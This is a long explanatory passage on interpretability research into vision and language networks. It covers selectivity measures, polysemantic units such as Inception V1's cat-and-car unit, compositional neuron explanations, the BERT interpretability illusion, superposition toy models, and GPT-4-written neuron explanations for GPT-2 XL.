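Gale and colleagues, whose recommendation to report hit rates and false alarms came up with the 2012 cat neuron, applied several measures of selectivity to the same units in AlexNet. One of these is precision on the top 60 images, as in the 2014 study of scene networks, except that they used ImageNet's labels instead of crowd workers. Another, class selectivity, compares a unit's average activation on its preferred category, μ_A, with its average on everything else, μ_rest:

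(μ_A − μ_rest) / (μ_A + μ_rest)

The result is 0 if the two averages are equal and 1 if the unit responds only to the category. A unit can score high while responding to only a small part of the category. Suppose a unit's activation is 20 on one in ten images of Monarch butterflies, 0 on the other nine, and 0.1 on average across all other images. Its average on the butterflies is 2, so its class selectivity is (2 − 0.1)/(2 + 0.1), or 0.90. In one of AlexNet's later layers, 1,487 of the 2,239 units tested had a class selectivity above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9.

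The measures gave very different pictures of one unit that seemed to detect Monarch butterflies:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Precision on the top 60 images | 98% (59 Monarchs) |
| Class selectivity | 0.92 |
| Share of all 1,241 Monarchs in the top 60 | 5% |
| Share of Monarchs with an activation of exactly 0 | 5.8% |
| Informedness at the best threshold | 0.82 |
| Share of images above that threshold that aren't Monarchs | over 99% |

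This unit is a clear Monarch detector by the 2014 criterion, but Gale and colleagues conclude that it isn't one, and that it responds to some unknown feature more common in Monarchs than in other things. The last row of the table overstates their case. Monarchs made up only 0.17% of the images, so if a unit responded to every Monarch and just 5% of the other images, about 97% of the images above its threshold would still be false alarms. The low hit rate in the top 60 is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how rare Monarchs are, but it is limited too, since a list of 60 images can't contain more than 5% of 1,241 Monarchs. The unit's informedness of 0.82 seems the fairest summary. The unit separates Monarchs from other images fairly well, but not nearly well enough to find them in a large collection.

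Gale and colleagues also looked at the unit that Network Dissection rated highest for buses in each of three networks. On average, buses activated these units more than other objects did, but none of the three reached 75% precision, and one scored zero. The two tests used different labels, which may explain part of the disagreement. Broden labels the pixels of the bus, but ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, so a bus in a photograph labelled "traffic light" can count as a false alarm.

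In a separate experiment, Gale and colleagues showed volunteers 100 optimised images for each unit and asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the volunteers said yes for 4.3% of the units in the last convolutional layer and 3.1% of those in the next layer, compared with 59.3% of the output units, which training had assigned to particular categories. These shares are far below the 76% in the table of crowd workers' judgements, but the two studies used different tests. The crowd workers saw photographs for units in a network trained on scenes, and could give answers such as "blue" or "striped". Gale's volunteers saw artificial images for units in a network trained on objects, and were told to say no if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture.

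### Concepts spread over several units

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, compared single units with the best direction for each concept, a comparison the rotation experiment had not made. For each of 682 Broden concepts, they picked the unit in AlexNet that best marked the concept's pixels. They also trained a weighted sum of all the units in the layer to mark the same pixels, then compared the two on images not used to choose the unit or the weights.

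The weighted sum matched or beat the best unit for 75.7% of the concepts in the last convolutional layer and 91.6% in the first. On the easier task of deciding whether a concept appears anywhere in the image, it did so for between 85% and 90% of the concepts in every layer. Even for colours, combinations sometimes did up to four times as well as the best unit.

The result is partly guaranteed, because a single unit is a weighted sum in which all the other weights are zero, so with enough training images the combination should never do worse than a single unit. When it did do worse, Fong and Vedaldi found that the concept usually had very few examples or covered a tiny part of the image. The number of units a combination needs is more informative. When they allowed only the units with the largest weights, performance at marking pixels peaked at about eight units for materials and parts, 16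 for objects and 128 for colours. A concept such as "dog" thus seems to be spread over more than one unit but far fewer than the layer's 256.

Many of the best single units missed their concept completely in some photographs. For "dog" and "train", the best unit had an IoU of zero on many images that contained the object, often because no part of its feature map passed the threshold. The score over the whole dataset doesn't show this, because a few large overlaps can make up for many misses. Fong and Vedaldi therefore recommend showing examples from across the range of scores instead of only the best ones. In their pictures for dogs and airplanes, the combination of units picked out the object even in most of the low-scoring examples, while the single unit did so only in the higher-scoring ones.

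Individual units also helped with several concepts. One unit was the best choice for sheep, horses and cows, and seemed to respond to the torso of a farm animal. That may be a single feature that Broden has no label for. Around 15% of the first-layer units were the best choice for 20 or more concepts, but there were far more concepts than units, so some units had to be the best choice for several.

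The two studies are compatible. Units are much easier to name than random directions, but a direction fitted to a concept usually represents it better than any one unit. Fong and Vedaldi also found that, for 82% of the concepts in the last convolutional layer, units that scored higher individually tended to get larger weights in the combination. Combinations scored two to four times as high as the best unit in networks trained with human labels, and five to six times as high in networks trained without them. The low counts for networks trained without labels in Network Dissection may therefore partly reflect concepts spread over more units rather than missing concepts.

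### Asking people to predict a unit's response

Scores based on labels can't measure how well a unit detects a pattern that is easy to recognise but has no label, such as the corner of a room. An alternative is to test whether people who have seen what activates a unit can predict its response to a new image. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) did this for 767 units in nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants, in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then had to say which of two new images activated it more, so someone guessing would be right 50% of the time on average.

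Participants got about 80% right when the examples were photographs, with little difference between networks. The largest network had 13 times as many weights as GoogLeNet, a 2014 design, and some networks had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. Neither the larger size nor the extra training images made the units easier to predict. Optimised images helped less than photographs in all the networks.

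The 80% figure applies to an easy version of the task, in which the new images were those that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. For two networks, Zimmermann and colleagues also tested new images from less extreme parts of the unit's activation range, first around the 99th percentile. Performance dropped sharply, and with optimised images it fell almost to chance. Seeing examples of a unit's strongest responses had taught people little about the rest of its behaviour.

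Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the task. They replaced the images that strongly activated the unit with images from the middle of its range, which should tell people almost nothing about what the unit responds to. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. Participants could rule out one of the new images because it looked like the examples of what the unit didn't respond to. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 had scored 83% and the transformer 80%. Subtracting these baselines puts the transformer ahead, with a margin of about 26 points compared with about 23 for ResNet-50.

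Colin and colleagues therefore designed two tests in which people don't choose from a pair. In one, people see what activates a feature and click where they expect it to be active in a new photograph. In the other, they describe the feature in their own words. The features were directions that a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, had extracted from the activations. The team used these instead of single units because they expected many single units to be polysemantic. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* also counts directions and sparse autoencoder features as units, so a recent claim about "interpretable units" may not be about single neurons.

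On the clicking test, where chance is 50, a transformer trained on labelled ImageNet photographs scored 86. Four newer general-purpose models of similar size scored between 71 and 80. Features active in a small, well-defined part of the image were easier to understand, and the correlation between how localized a model's features were on average and its score was 0.91. The team found no significant relationship between a model's score and its accuracy on visual tasks, but six models are too few to rule one out.

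Human tests are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) proposes simulating the participants on a computer. According to Colin and colleagues, a 2024 study simulated them using a measure of how similar two images look, and its scores correlated with human results. That study traced most of the differences between models to a minority of units that were very hard to interpret. But the automated score copies the two-image task, so it may also have the flaw that Colin and colleagues found.

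People are also poor judges of how well they understand a feature. Participants in the 2026 study were most confident about their descriptions of features from a model called DINOv2, but DINOv2 came last on the clicking test and on how similar different people's descriptions were.

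## Units that respond to unrelated inputs

The scores and tests described so far mostly give each unit a single name, but some units need two or more because they respond strongly to things that seem unrelated. Researchers first described such units while working on better optimised images. The supplement to *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) discusses a few, and this is the earliest mention in machine learning that Black, Sharkey and colleagues could find when they reviewed the history for the company Conjecture. The best-known example, a unit that responds to cats and cars, appeared a year later in *Feature Visualization*.

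### How a second meaning stays hidden

Suppose a unit responds to both cats and cars, and a collection contains 100 photographs of each. The unit's activations are spread evenly between 8 and 12 on the cats and between 6 and 10 on the cars, and are close to 0 on everything else. The top twenty photographs, with activations above about 11.2, all show cats. The first car ranks about 51st, so a researcher who stops at twenty will name the unit "cat", even though almost any car activates it strongly.

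Activation maximisation can miss the cars too, because gradient ascent climbs from its starting image to a single peak. Nguyen and colleagues started it from blends of two photographs, one of ostrich heads against a blue sky and the other of ostriches on a distant plain. Whatever the proportions of the blend, the search usually produced one kind of scene or the other, not a mixture. Starting from random pixels can instead produce an unrecognisable jumble of colours and fragments, because different parts of the picture may develop towards different things that activate the unit.

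### Grouping the photographs first

Nguyen and colleagues wanted a separate picture for each kind of input. They worked with a close variant of AlexNet and began with its output units. The "grocery store" unit has to respond both to rows of fruit and to a shop front seen from the car park. They called such units multifaceted. For a unit in a hidden layer, their method works as follows:

1. Take the 1,000 photographs, out of 50,000, that activate the unit most.
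2. Record the whole layer's activations on each photograph (4,096 numbers in the later layers) and compress them to the 50 combinations that vary most.
3. Use a program called t-SNE to place the photographs on a flat map, with similar activations close together.
4. Divide the map into ten clusters.
5. Average the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster, pixel by pixel.
6. Run activation maximisation ten times, starting from each of these averages instead of from random pixels.

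For the "bell pepper" output unit, a similar procedure gave separate images of red, yellow and green peppers. The images for each hidden unit in the first two layers showed no noticeable variety. From the third layer on, the images for a single unit differed increasingly, at first in rotation and colour and, in later layers, in the kind of object.

One unit in the sixth layer responded to underwater subjects but also to bells, human faces and trucks. The 15 photographs that activated it most included turtles, divers, whales and sharks, and its optimised image looked like a cross between a turtle and a scuba diver. The bells, faces and trucks appeared in the clusters of photographs but not in the optimised images. Even when the team started the optimisation from an average of faces or of cars, the result looked something like a turtle in goggles.

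Nguyen and colleagues then tried to find out which pixels in the photographs activated the unit. One technique gave results too noisy to read. Another highlighted the outlines of divers, heads, bells and wheels, which suggested that the unit might respond to a rounded outline vaguely like a pair of goggles. In that case it would have one unfamiliar meaning instead of several familiar ones. The team could not decide between these explanations.

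Clusters alone can't establish whether a unit responds to unrelated inputs. The method divides the photographs into ten groups because the researchers chose that number, and it would also produce ten groups for a unit that responds only to red peppers. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) applies a related idea to the language model GPT-2 small. It groups the text examples that activate a unit and uses the distances between them as a rough measure of how polysemantic the unit is. This avoids judging by eye, but two passages can be far apart by such a measure and still share the property that activates the unit.

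### Optimising several images at once

*Feature Visualization* reports that starting optimisation from varied photographs had limited success. It proposes a simpler method that optimises several images together, both to activate the unit and to differ from one another.

To compare two images, the method first summarises how the channels in a layer respond to each. If aᵢ(x, y) is the activation of channel i at position (x, y), the summary is a table of numbers G, called a Gram matrix:

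Gᵢⱼ = Σ aᵢ(x, y) · aⱼ(x, y), summed over all positions

The diversity term is then

D = − Σ cos(Gᵖ, G^q), summed over all ordered pairs of different images p and q

where cos is the cosine similarity of the two tables, read as long lists of numbers. The search maximises D together with the unit's activation on each image.

Suppose a layer has two channels, one for fur and one for metal, and two positions. On image A, the fur channel has activations of 2 and 1, and the metal channel has none. The only non-zero entry in its Gram matrix is the one for fur with itself, 2² + 1² = 5. On image B, the fur activations are swapped to 1 and 2. The Gram matrix is the same, so the similarity between A and B is 1. Image C has no fur and metal activations of 2 and 1. Its only non-zero entry is the one for metal with itself, so its similarity to A is 0. The term therefore rewards a change of texture or content,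 but not a change of position alone. If the unit responds to both fur and metal, the search can activate it and keep the images dissimilar by making one furry and another metallic.

If the unit responds to only one thing, the images must still differ, so the search may add details unrelated to the unit. *Feature Visualization* notes that unrelated eyes can appear for this reason. The images may also divide a category in unnatural ways. For a unit that responds to balls, the method found several types of ball but did not neatly separate footballs from golf or tennis balls. The images therefore need checking against photographs, as with the fur unit described earlier.

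### The cat-and-car unit

Unit 55 of layer mixed4e in Inception V1 (also known as GoogLeNet) is the standard example of a mixed unit. With the diversity term, some of its optimised images show cats, some foxes, and some cars. *Feature Visualization* describes it as responding to two types of animal face and to car bodies, and concludes that single units are "not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding a network.

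*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the same unit slightly differently, as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. This list leaves out foxes and adds cat legs. The difference is small, since cats and foxes look alike, but it is a reminder that both descriptions come from people looking at pictures. Neither includes a figure for how often the unit responds to each kind of input or how much of its activity the list covers.

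The unit is mixed because it responds to cars as well as cats. The cat legs alone would not make it mixed, since a unit for parts of cats would be coherent. Olah and colleagues reject explanations based on a resemblance between cars and cats, such as the pair of round, shiny things that both have side by side at the front. They argue that the unit detects the things that appear in the optimised images, which are the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and the shiny fronts of cars, rather than a subtle feature they share.

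If the unit responded only to a pair of shiny circles, activation maximisation should produce shiny circles on all sorts of backgrounds, and there would be no reason for whiskers to appear with one pair and a bonnet with the other. The unit also responds to furry legs, which have no shiny circles, so this explanation is even less likely.

This argument is good but incomplete, because the diversity term can itself introduce irrelevant details, and the constraints that make optimised images look natural may favour details that usually appear together, such as whiskers near a cat's eyes. A more direct test would show the network two marbles on a table, a cat with its eyes closed and a car with its headlights covered. If shiny circles were the common property, the marbles should activate the unit strongly and the other two should not. *Zoom In* relies on the optimised images for unit 55, whereas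 it gives seven kinds of evidence for units that respond to curves, including responses to artificial curves drawn at many angles and a version of the units with weights set by hand.

### Could the network have a concept that people lack?

Ruling out shiny circles doesn't rule out every property that cat faces, cat legs and car fronts could share. The network may group them by something that people have no word for and would not think to test.

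People do overlook such properties. One family of units in Inception V1 at first confused Olah and colleagues. The units turned out to respond to fine detail on one side and smooth, blurred areas on the other, which helps find the edge of an object when the background is out of focus. A researcher who only listed the objects in the top photographs might have concluded that these units respond to unrelated things. The goggle-like outline that Nguyen and colleagues suspected would be a similar case.

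The forum post *polysemanticity is a misnomer* argues that this happens often in language models. Its author imagines a culture with separate words for a gate for people and a gate for vehicles. To someone from that culture, the English word "gate" might seem to have two meanings, although English speakers see one. The author looked at units in GPT-2 XL and found mostly abstract but unified themes, such as the closing remarks of sales emails. One unit responded to both erotic stories and cooking instructions, which seemed to share a theme of physical pleasure.

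The theme in the last example needs testing, because people can find a theme for almost any two things after seeing them. "Pleasure" would be a real discovery if it correctly predicted other inputs the unit responds to, such as descriptions of hot baths and massages. The post reports no such test, so "pleasure" may only be shorthand for "sex and food".

The same standard applies to unit 55. Beyond the trivial fact that its inputs all activate it, a hidden concept explains something only if it predicts, better than the list does, which other pictures will activate the unit and which cats and cars won't. Researchers found such a concept for the blur-detecting units after closer study, but for unit 55 the list is still the better description. Someone may find a better one, so calling a unit polysemantic is a provisional judgement about the best description available.

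A concept joining cats to cars may also not be worth learning, because the network has to give photographs of cats and cars different labels. Units in early layers often respond to both, but they detect edges and curves, which are the same small patterns in each. Whiskers and bonnets are large, distinctive patterns, and if one unit responds to both, later layers must tell them apart again.

### Broad, invariant and polysemantic units

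Many units that respond to different-looking inputs are not polysemantic. The glossary in *Zoom In* defines a polysemantic feature as one that responds to multiple unrelated latent variables, meaning underlying properties of the scene, and calls a feature pure if it responds to only one. The glossary treats polysemantic features as a special case of multifaceted features, which respond to several different cases, related or not.

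| Unit | What activates it | What the inputs share | Polysemantic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V1, mixed5a, unit 9 | Balls of several types | All are balls | No, it is broad |
| Inception V1, dog-head unit | Dog heads seen from many angles | The same kind of object | No, it is invariant |
| AlexNet variant, "grocery store" output | Rows of fruit, shop fronts | The same kind of place | No, it is multifaceted |
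| Inception V1, mixed4e, unit 55 | Cat faces, cat legs, car fronts | Nothing anyone has found | Yes |

Visual similarity does not determine whether two inputs are related. A row of apples looks nothing like a shop front, but the two are related because a shop can have apples on display inside. A cat's face arguably looks more like the front of a car, but the two have no such connection.

The way a network computes a unit's response does not show whether the inputs it responds to are related. Olah and colleagues traced how Inception V1 builds its dog-head unit. Over three layers, the network keeps separate units for left-facing and right-facing heads, and each group suppresses the other. A later unit then responds to either. A unit for "cat or car" could combine its two inputs in the same way. The dog-head unit is coherent because both of its inputs are heads, and a person has to recognise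 that.

Relatedness is a matter of degree, so some units will be hard to classify. The Jennifer Aniston neuron, for example, also fired for her co-star. Whether it counts as mixed depends on how closely related we require its inputs to be.

The distinction between units with several unrelated meanings and units that are merely broad or invariant matters when trying to understand a network through the connections between its units. A strong connection from a wheel unit to a car unit is easy to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if two connected units each have five unrelated meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and the weight alone doesn't show which of them the network uses. Broad or invariant units don't cause this problem, because the same interpretation of the connection is right for every input.

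### Where the word comes from

The idea is older than the term "polysemanticity". Black and colleagues note that in 1981 Geoffrey Hinton discussed the possibility of units that respond to several features, and that neuroscientists call a similar property of brain cells "mixed selectivity". In 2017 *Feature Visualization* described "strange mixtures of ideas".

"Polysemantic" seems to have caught on through *Zoom In*, published in March 2020. The essay's glossary lists both new terms and existing but uncommon ones without marking which are which, so it is unclear from it whether the essay coined the word. Chris Olah had presented the essay's ideas in a 2019 talk, so the word may have circulated a little earlier. By June 2020 other researchers were using it in papers. The word is not ideal for units that respond to unrelated inputs, because linguists normally call a word polysemous when its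 meanings are related, like the mouth of a person and the mouth of a river. They use "homonym" when the meanings are unrelated, as with the two kinds of bat.

The word "polysemantic" describes what a unit responds to but doesn't explain why. The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. People sometimes use the two terms as if they meant the same thing.

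### Describing units with logical formulas

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) estimated how many units respond to unrelated inputs by extending Network Dissection, which names a unit after the labelled concept that best overlaps with its strongest activations. Their descriptions could combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT, as in "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

Suppose a unit's mask, the set of pixels where it is most active, covers 100 pixels: 40 on cats, 40 on cars and 20 on other things. Cats and cars each cover 200 pixels in the whole collection. The overlap score (IoU) for "cat" is 40 / (100 + 200 − 40), or 0.15. For "cat OR car" it is 80 / (100 + 400 − 80), or 0.19. The longer formula scores higher and includes the second meaning, which the original method would have left out.

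There are too many possible formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas used beam search, building formulas up one concept at a time and keeping the ten best at each step. They applied it to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network trained to recognise scenes, with 1,105 concepts to choose from. The average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. One unit that the single-concept method would label "bullring" responded to sports grounds in general, except football fields.

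They then picked 128 units at random and inspected each by hand along with its formula. They judged 88 (69%) to have a meaningful combination of concepts and 40 (31%) to be polysemantic. The table gives examples from their appendix.

| Unit | Best single concept (IoU) | Best formula with up to three concepts (IoU) | Their description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Vineyard (0.057) | Vineyard OR orchard OR corn field (0.127) | Fields of plants |
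| 27 | Cockpit (0.032) | Cockpit OR wave OR viaduct (0.054) | Dome-like things |
| 21 | Bookcase (0.063) | Bookcase OR fire station OR book (0.098) | Polysemantic: bookcases and fire stations |
| 12 | Dining room (0.042) | (Dining room AND table) OR fire escape (0.072) | Polysemantic: dining rooms, fire escapes and others |
| 4 | Courthouse (0.025) | Courthouse OR throne room OR ballroom (0.049) | Polysemantic: columns and chandeliers |

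Mu and Andreas used the pictures, rather than the formulas, to decide whether a unit was polysemantic. Of the 88 meaningful units, 28 had formulas whose words seem unrelated, but the pictures showed a common visual property. One responded to cradles, buses and fire escapes, which all have vertical rails, a feature the collection has no label for. If Mu and Andreas had relied on the words alone, they would have counted 68 units, or 53%, as polysemantic. These 28 units are the best evidence that apparently unrelated inputs can share a property, and that looking carefully at the pictures often reveals it.

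The 31% could be too high or too low, because it depends on what the researchers counted as a single idea. They accepted "dome-like things" as one idea covering cockpits, waves and viaducts, but called unit 4 polysemantic, although courthouses, throne rooms and ballrooms are all grand buildings or rooms. Someone else might have classified these two units the other way round. Even with perfect judgement, a random sample of 128 units would leave an uncertainty of about plus or minus eight percentage points. The figure also applies to only one layer of one network.

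A few terms in a ten-concept formula may also match the neuron only by chance in the images used. Adding a concept with OR raises the IoU whenever its newly covered pixels inside the mask, divided by those outside, exceed the current IoU. When the IoU is about 0.1, a concept needs only about one new pixel inside the mask for every ten outside. That is still far more than chance would usually produce, because a mask covers just 0.5% of all pixels, but with over a thousand concepts to choose from, some of them rare, a few may reach it by chance. Beam search can also miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) develops a search that is certain to find it.

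The mask may also exclude some of a unit's meanings entirely. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, object that the formulas describe only a unit's highest activations. They divide the activations into several ranges and look for a formula for each. In the earlier example, a high enough threshold would exclude every car from the mask, and no formula, however long, would include cars.

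Mu and Andreas also found that a second meaning can affect the network's answers. One unit that contributes to the label "clean room", the kind of sterile room used to make computer chips, also responds to ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the network's answer changed from "corridor" to "clean room". This worked fairly reliably as long as the igloo was big enough. It did not work on the other networks they tried, so this mixture seems to be specific to one network. In that network, though, the unit's response to igloos counts toward the label "clean room" in the later computation.

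A unit that is easy to describe doesn't necessarily help the network. In the scene network, the better a unit's formula fitted, the more accurate the network was on images that activated it (a correlation of 0.31). In a second network, which predicts whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was −0.60. Its easily described units responded to crude clues, such as the word "nobody" in the second sentence, which the network associated with contradiction. When Mu and Andreas changed "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the network wrongly classified the sentence as contradicting a description of three women preparing a meal.

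### A BERT unit with three apparent meanings

A unit in a language model can also seem to have different meanings depending on which dataset its top examples come from. In one dataset, unit 221 of BERT appeared to respond to questions about song titles. In sentences from Wikipedia, its top examples described historical events, or perhaps just began with a date. In sentences from novels, they described people taking out or handing over objects, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

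*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* tested whether this was typical. The researchers chose 25 units at random. Two people then looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained the top sentences for a unit, the top sentences for a random direction, or sentences drawn at random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for units and 82% of the sets for random directions, but in only 14% of the randomly drawn sets. Units had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

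Random directions gave just as many patterns as BERT's units, even though nobody trained those directions to mean anything. This is evidence against each unit having two or three meanings. There was already less reason to expect the units in this study to be special, because they are coordinates of the layer's final output, which are more like the coordinates of a residual stream than like the units of a convolutional layer.

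The researchers propose three causes. First, the datasets occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest along any direction come from a different region in each dataset. A simple classifier could tell from the activations which dataset a sentence came from. Second, sentences on similar subjects lie close together within a region, so if one question about a song is far along a direction, others probably are too. Third, people see patterns that aren't there. The six annotators differed widely in how many patterns they reported, from about 0.5 per set to more than 1.5.

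To test the second cause, the researchers compared the top sentences for each direction with those sentences' nearest neighbours in the whole activation space. The two groups were significantly more similar when the annotators had found a pattern than when they hadn't. A few unusual sentences also appeared repeatedly among the top examples. In the dataset of questions, the most isolated 1% of sentences supplied 48% of these examples, but the illusion persisted when the researchers left those sentences out.

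So the song titles and the business cards may not be meanings of unit 221 in the way that cats and cars are meanings of unit 55. To look for more stable patterns, the researchers sorted the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether each word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. By chance, 1.7% of the combinations of unit and word would show such a trend. Within any single dataset, between 23% and 30% did, but only 1.9% showed one in all four. That is still far more than chance would produce across four datasets, so some units do track something consistent. The words involved most often were ordinary ones such as "can", "is" and "if", which a person reading ten sentences would be unlikely to identify as their common theme.

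## Why a unit answers to several things, and how they are separated

Unit 221 in BERT may not really represent song titles, but unit 55 in Inception V1 does seem to represent both cats and cars. The leading explanation for such mixed units is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units by using overlapping directions.

### Three features in two units

Suppose a layer has only two units, and the network has to keep track of cats, dogs and cars. A cat sets the units to (1, 0), a dog to (0, 1) and a car to (1, 1), and the activations add up when a photograph contains two of these things. The first unit therefore responds to both cats and cars. Its activation alone can't tell them apart, but the next layer can, using weighted sums of the two units and replacing negative totals with zero:

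| Photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Cat: unit 1 − unit 2 | Dog: unit 2 − unit 1 | Car: unit 1 + unit 2 − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Cat and dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The code works when only one thing is present. It also works for a cat next to a car, although the reading for the car is too high. But a cat and a dog together are encoded exactly like a car, so the network misses both animals and detects a car that isn't there.

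The alternative is to give cats and dogs a unit each and ignore cars, which means always answering "no car". Suppose each of the three things appears independently, with the same probability, and count one error for each thing that the network gets wrong:

| Chance that each thing is present | Errors per 10,000 photographs with shared units | Errors if the network ignores cars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 6,250 | 5,000 |
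| 1 in 10 | 290 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 3 | 100 |

Sharing a unit between features is a very good idea when the features are rare, or "sparse", and a bad one when they are common. But if cats and dogs never appeared together, sharing a unit between them would cause no errors, however common they were.

With only two units, the directions have to overlap a lot (the cosine similarity between cat and car is 0.71). A layer of n units has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. In a large layer, each feature can therefore overlap slightly with many others, and a threshold can remove most of the resulting noise.

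### A car feature spread over dog units

*Zoom In* describes a feature that has its own unit in one layer but shares units with other features in the next. Layer mixed4c of Inception V1 contains a unit that responds to cars, with incoming weights that favour wheels at the bottom of its window and car windows at the top. Olah and colleagues expected the next layer to have a car unit too, but the network spreads the car feature over several units that seem mainly to detect other things, especially dogs.

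Some units respond to both cars and dogs even though the network had already separated the two one layer earlier, so the mixing can't be due to an inability to fully separate them. Olah and colleagues suggest that sharing a unit frees other units for more important tasks, and that later layers can still recover the dog feature as long as cars and dogs don't appear together.

This is good evidence that the mixing isn't just a failure to tell things apart, but the evidence comes from reading the weights of one circuit. The essay reports no test on photographs of dogs in cars, where the explanation predicts mistakes. It also doesn't show that the layer represents more features than it has units. Showing that would require a complete list of the features, which nobody has for a real network.

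### Experiments with a known list of features

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic and Harvard got around this problem by making up the features. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A number is 0 with probability S, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, h = Wx, and then tries to rebuild it:

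x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative totals with zero. Training minimizes Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance the researchers assigned to feature i.

The simplest case has two features and one hidden number, h, with weights of 1 and −1 and no bias. For the input (0.8, 0), h is 0.8. Multiplying h by the weights again gives (0.8, −0.8), and ReLU turns this into (0.8, 0), which matches the input. Without ReLU, the network would give −0.8 for the absent feature. The method fails only when both features are present. For the input (0.8, 0.5), h is 0.3 and the output is (0.3, 0).

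The team trained networks with 20 features and five hidden numbers, making each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. Without ReLU, the network always represented only the five most important features. With ReLU, it did the same when all the features were always present. As the features became rarer, it represented more of them, at first in opposite pairs like the one above. In another experiment, the network had two hidden numbers and five equally important features, each present 5% of the time. The five features' directions formed a regular pentagon.

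The hidden layer in these networks has no privileged basis, so Elhage and colleagues created one by applying ReLU to that layer as well. With ten features and five units, common features tended to get a unit each, but as features became rarer, units came to represent several at once. Some networks had both single-feature and mixed units. These small networks were hard to train, so the team trained 1,000 for each setting and showed the one with the lowest error. The networks shown may therefore be tidier than typical ones.

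A further experiment trained the network to compute the absolute values of 100 features using 40 units. Here too the network used superposition when the features were rare enough, and the most important features tended to have dedicated units. Many units had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others, so nearly all of such a unit's strongest activations would come from its main feature.

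Which features share space depends on how often they occur together. Features that never occurred together tended to overlap, while features that usually occurred together got perpendicular directions if there was room. Separately trained networks may therefore mix the same features, which would make it harder to find mixed units by comparing networks.

These experiments show that ordinary training can produce superposition, and that the rarity of the features matters. But the researchers chose in advance to have more features than units and to train the network to rebuild all of them. They wrote that it was "very unclear" how much of this applies to real networks.

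### Mixed units without superposition

A layer can have mixed units even if it has room for every feature. Suppose there are two features, and a cat sets two units to (1, 1) while a car sets them to (1, −1), so the first unit responds to both. Half the sum of the units gives the cat, and half the difference gives the car. If both are present, the activations are (2, 0), and the formulas give 1 and 1. Rotating the layer would give each feature its own unit, as reversing the rotation did in the experiment by Bau and colleagues. No rotation can do this for a layer in superposition, because it has more features than perpendicular directions.

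Some information may not lie along fixed directions. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, the character count follows a curve. Training also sometimes produces mixed units in small networks that have more than enough units for each feature to have its own. So we would expect mixed units under superposition, but finding one doesn't prove that a layer is in superposition.

### Labelling every unit in GPT-2 XL

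In language models, most units seem to respond to several things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) describes a unit in a small model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

Larger surveys needed automation. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write a short explanation for each of the 307,200 units in GPT-2 XL's feed-forward layers. GPT-4 then predicted each unit's activations from its explanation, and the explanation's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. The explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 units, or 1.7%. According to OpenAI's post of the same title, more than 1,000 units scored at least 0.8, but most of them were not very interesting.

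The low scores don't show that the other 98% are mixed. GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, and asking it to look for counterexamples and revise its explanations raised the scores. A unit might also have a single meaning that is hard to put in a short phrase.

Even the high scores, however, overstated how well the explanations fitted. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 units they counted as scoring at least 0.8. On average, only 64% of the phrases that fitted an explanation activated the unit, and only 50% of the phrases that activated the unit fitted the explanation. One unit labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not to "Thursday" in another. The test is strict because it counts any activation above zero.

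The scores did not reflect these errors because each was based on only ten passages, five that activated the unit most strongly and five chosen at random. If GPT-4 describes a unit as responding to "the years 2000 and 2001" when it responds only to 2000, the five random passages are very unlikely to mention 2001 and expose the mistake.

Huang and colleagues also replaced a unit's activation with its value from another sentence, to see whether the model's answer changed to match. To test a unit labelled "years", for example, they might have the model complete "The year after 2023 is" using the unit's activation from a sentence about a different year. They found no evidence that the units played the causal role their labels implied. The labels may be wrong, or they may be right but the information is spread over many units.

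### Finding a feature across several units

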